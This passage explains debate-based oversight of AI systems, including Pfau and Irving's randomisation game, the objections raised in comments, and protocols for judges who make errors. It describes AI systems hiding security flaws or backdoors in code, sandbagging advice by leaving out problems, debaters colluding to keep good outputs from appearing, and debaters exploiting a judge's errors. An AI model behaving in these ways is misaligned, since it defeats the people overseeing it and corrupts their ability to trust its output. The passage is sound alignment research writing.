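
Pfau and Irving conclude that at least half of Alice's outputs are good by making a *symmetric-solutions assumption*. They assume that every bad output is near a good one with a similar visible reward, such as the same program without its security flaw. But the conclusion also requires each bad output to have a different good partner. A program with ten places to hide a flaw has 1,023 flawed versions and only one clean one, so choosing uniformly among them would almost always give a flawed program.

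Computer scientists often restrict a choice with a random hash function, as in the method for isolating one valid output. Alice would have to find a good output whose k-bit hash is all zeros. The judge would raise k until her reward began to fall, which would show roughly how many good outputs existed. Pfau and Irving reject this approach because k might have to be in the thousands, and no efficient method finds an output that meets so many conditions. A small k would not restrict Alice enough because, as UK AISI points out, she could keep rewording her preferred solution until its hash was all zeros. With k = 20, this would take about a million attempts.

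The uniform equilibrium is as hard to compute as the ideal random choice, so Pfau and Irving suggest limiting Bob to classifiers he can describe in a short prompt. The classifier labels an output as evil if the prompt makes a base model, a language model without further training, less likely to produce it. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice gains nothing by varying the names. If short prompts can describe every property that matters for safety, training could be exponentially faster than with a reward for random wording. But if Alice and Bob share a harmful goal, they could cooperate to keep good outputs from appearing during training.

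Alice also has to be able to choose at random. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested language models on a game in which players should be unpredictable. Without a random-number tool, the models made the same choice nearly every time. Even when given the probabilities to use, they usually picked the more likely action. Some models that had the tool did not use it when their own prize was larger. Training against Bob might correct this, since he would learn to exploit any habit, but we can't assume the debaters will reach the equilibrium.

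### Objections to the game

Commenters on the post questioned both the problem and the solution. Pfau and Irving's example was an AI system that gives sound research advice but leaves out problems the researchers have overlooked. One commenter called this sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and said that if people could recognise the omission, they would prefer advice that mentioned the problems, and training could reward that advice. The commenter thought the harder case was an output that does well on everything people can check but contains a hidden fault, such as a subtle security flaw.

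A reply defending the proposal gave two cases that ordinary comparisons might miss. The system might easily find a harmful output whose harm is hard to explain. Or the harm might build up over many steps, each of which looks innocent to a judge who can't review them all. Random choices would make it harder for the system to coordinate those steps.

Another objection was that the game could make a well-behaved Alice worse. If Bob has a classifier that detects harmful outputs, he can reverse it to label harmless ones as evil. An Alice who always behaves well would then lose, so she would have an incentive to cause harm about half the time. The objector saw no way to reduce that rate to nearly zero.

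The reply was that most high-reward outputs are probably harmless, so an Alice who always behaves well is already close to the random ideal. The objector answered that this relies on the ideal that short prompts were meant to avoid. The proposal's defender agreed that restricting the classifiers makes a significant difference and separated three aims. The game might keep Alice from always giving the same kind of output, and might stop her from pursuing one hidden goal across many tasks. The third aim, making every kind of harmful output rare, would require a very strong assumption, which the defender doubted would hold for backdoors in code.

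The main alternative in the comments was to keep the AI system close to human behaviour. People would continue partly finished outputs as well and as safely as they could, and a second model would learn to imitate them. Training would penalise the first system for departing from the imitator, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If people would add a strange line of code one time in 1,000 and the system always adds it, the penalty is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If people would add the line half the time, the penalty is about 0.7. The method therefore strongly discourages unusual choices but leaves some freedom among common ones.

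The defender agreed that such a penalty would be worth adding, but said it could limit the system to human ability and needs a continuing supply of skilled human work. The commenter who proposed the penalty didn't want to replace people with a base model, because a base model might have harmful goals or be much less capable.

Pfau and Irving report no experiments. A test proposed in the comments would first train a model to write code with security flaws, then train it on the game. If the rate of flaws quickly returned to normal, that would be good evidence for the method. The game seems most useful for long outputs such as code and plans. For a single grade, a smaller tolerance is a simpler way to limit Alice's freedom.

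### When the judge is wrong

So far, the oracle's answers have defined the truth, but real people make mistakes. Asking more people removes random errors but not shared ones, and UK AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Their experiments tested simple forms of oversight, not debate.

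*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes a protocol for a judge who makes a limited number of errors in unknown places. It assumes that the oracle H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. Before the debate, Bob chooses a classifier that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the oracle's answer with any answer he likes.

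If Alice is lying, an honest Bob can correct the oracle's errors. If she is telling the truth, a dishonest Bob can replace correct answers with false ones, so she needs an argument that still holds despite them. With unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to a fraction ε of errors.

Suppose μ weights the rubric's 255 one-point items equally and ε is 5%. Bob can overrule up to 12 items. If the correct grade is 183, he can lower it only to 171, so Alice can still defend the claim that it is at least 128. She can also defend a continuous report of 183 with a tolerance of 12 points. But she can't defend the claim that the grade is exactly 183 or that it is odd, because Bob can refute either by overruling one item.

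Irving leaves open whether μ should be the distribution of questions that people normally receive or the distribution that trained debaters send to the judge. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions. If the debaters learn to ask only questions from that 1%, the judge is wrong every time. The debaters' distribution is easy to observe, but the claim that people make few errors on it is stronger than the same claim about ordinary questions.

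Bob's classifier is also too large to write down, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving solves this by saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. The judge asks Cliff whether to overrule the oracle on a question, then resets him so that he can't adapt to earlier questions. The judge can confirm that Cliff doesn't overrule the oracle too often by asking him about random questions drawn from μ. Measuring his rate to within half a percentage point takes about 74,000 questions, none of which needs a human answer. But Cliff has to work out his strategy for the whole debate in advance.

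In a comment, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε when many questions have no known correct answers to compare with people's judgements. Dai also described a debate about whether a program ever halts, with an oracle that answers this question for any program. The programs relevant to the debate are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could overrule the oracle on every one of them and stay within his limit. The same could happen with human judgement. If μ covers a million questions and ε is 1%, Bob can overrule 10,000 answers, far more than the few hundred in a grading rubric.

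Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would help to estimate ε if μ were known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful work and then lower it slightly. Irving acknowledged that this sets ε for competitiveness rather than safety. The reply didn't address the halting example, which suggests that μ must be specific to the debate's subject.

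Roger Dearnaley commented that a single error rate is too simple. Tired or rushed people make fairly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. UK AISI lists as a related open problem whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit human bias.

Judge errors during training can also do lasting damage. Lechner and colleagues show that for any constant d above 1, debaters can learn some problems with d mistakes if the judge is always right. On these problems, if the judge is wrong in k rounds, every learner can be forced into a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. The share of mistakes in debate can therefore remain several times higher than the share of judge errors, whereas in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from k errors, the share of mistakes eventually approaches the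 share of errors.

### More bits, more places to be wrong

Asking for a longer output can give Alice more of the judge's errors to exploit. The following derivation shows how quickly the risk grows, though it is not a published theorem. Suppose each of m output bits depends on its own question of judgement, and the judge is wrong about each question with probability ε. Alice needs only one question that the judge gets wrong. She can write the false bit, and if Bob disputes it, the judge will rule in her favour. If the errors are independent, the chance that she has at least one such question is

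1 − (1 − ε)^m.

If the judge has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about each bit, the chance that it is wrong about at least one is 7.7% for 8 bits and 92% for 256 bits. To keep this risk below 5% for 256 bits, the judge can be wrong about no more than one question in 5,000. Limiting the debate to one dispute doesn't help, because Alice chooses which bit to falsify.

If the errors are not independent, the risk can be anywhere from ε to mε. When the judge's errors tend to occur together, fewer outputs contain one, but those that do may contain many. The risk also grows more slowly if the bits share their questions, as the eight bits of a rubric grade do. A continuous report of an average grade depends on only one question, but any bias in the answer shifts the result by the same amount. If experts grade a paper three points too high, the judge will accept that grade.

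Bob's power to overrule the oracle doesn't solve this problem for long outputs. Suppose each bit depends on a majority of 99 smaller questions, 66 of which support the correct bit, so that 17 errors would change the bit. If ε is 1% and μ weights all the questions equally, Bob can overrule 7 answers for an 8-bit output, which is too few to change any bit. For an 18-bit output he can overrule 17, and if he uses them all on one bit, he can make an honest Alice lose. For a 256-bit output he can overrule 253, more than the 99 questions behind any one bit.

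The judge could prevent this by limiting Bob to 1% of the questions behind each bit. But an honest Bob could then correct the judge's errors only if they were spread thinly over the bits, and errors from a shared bias may all affect the same bit.
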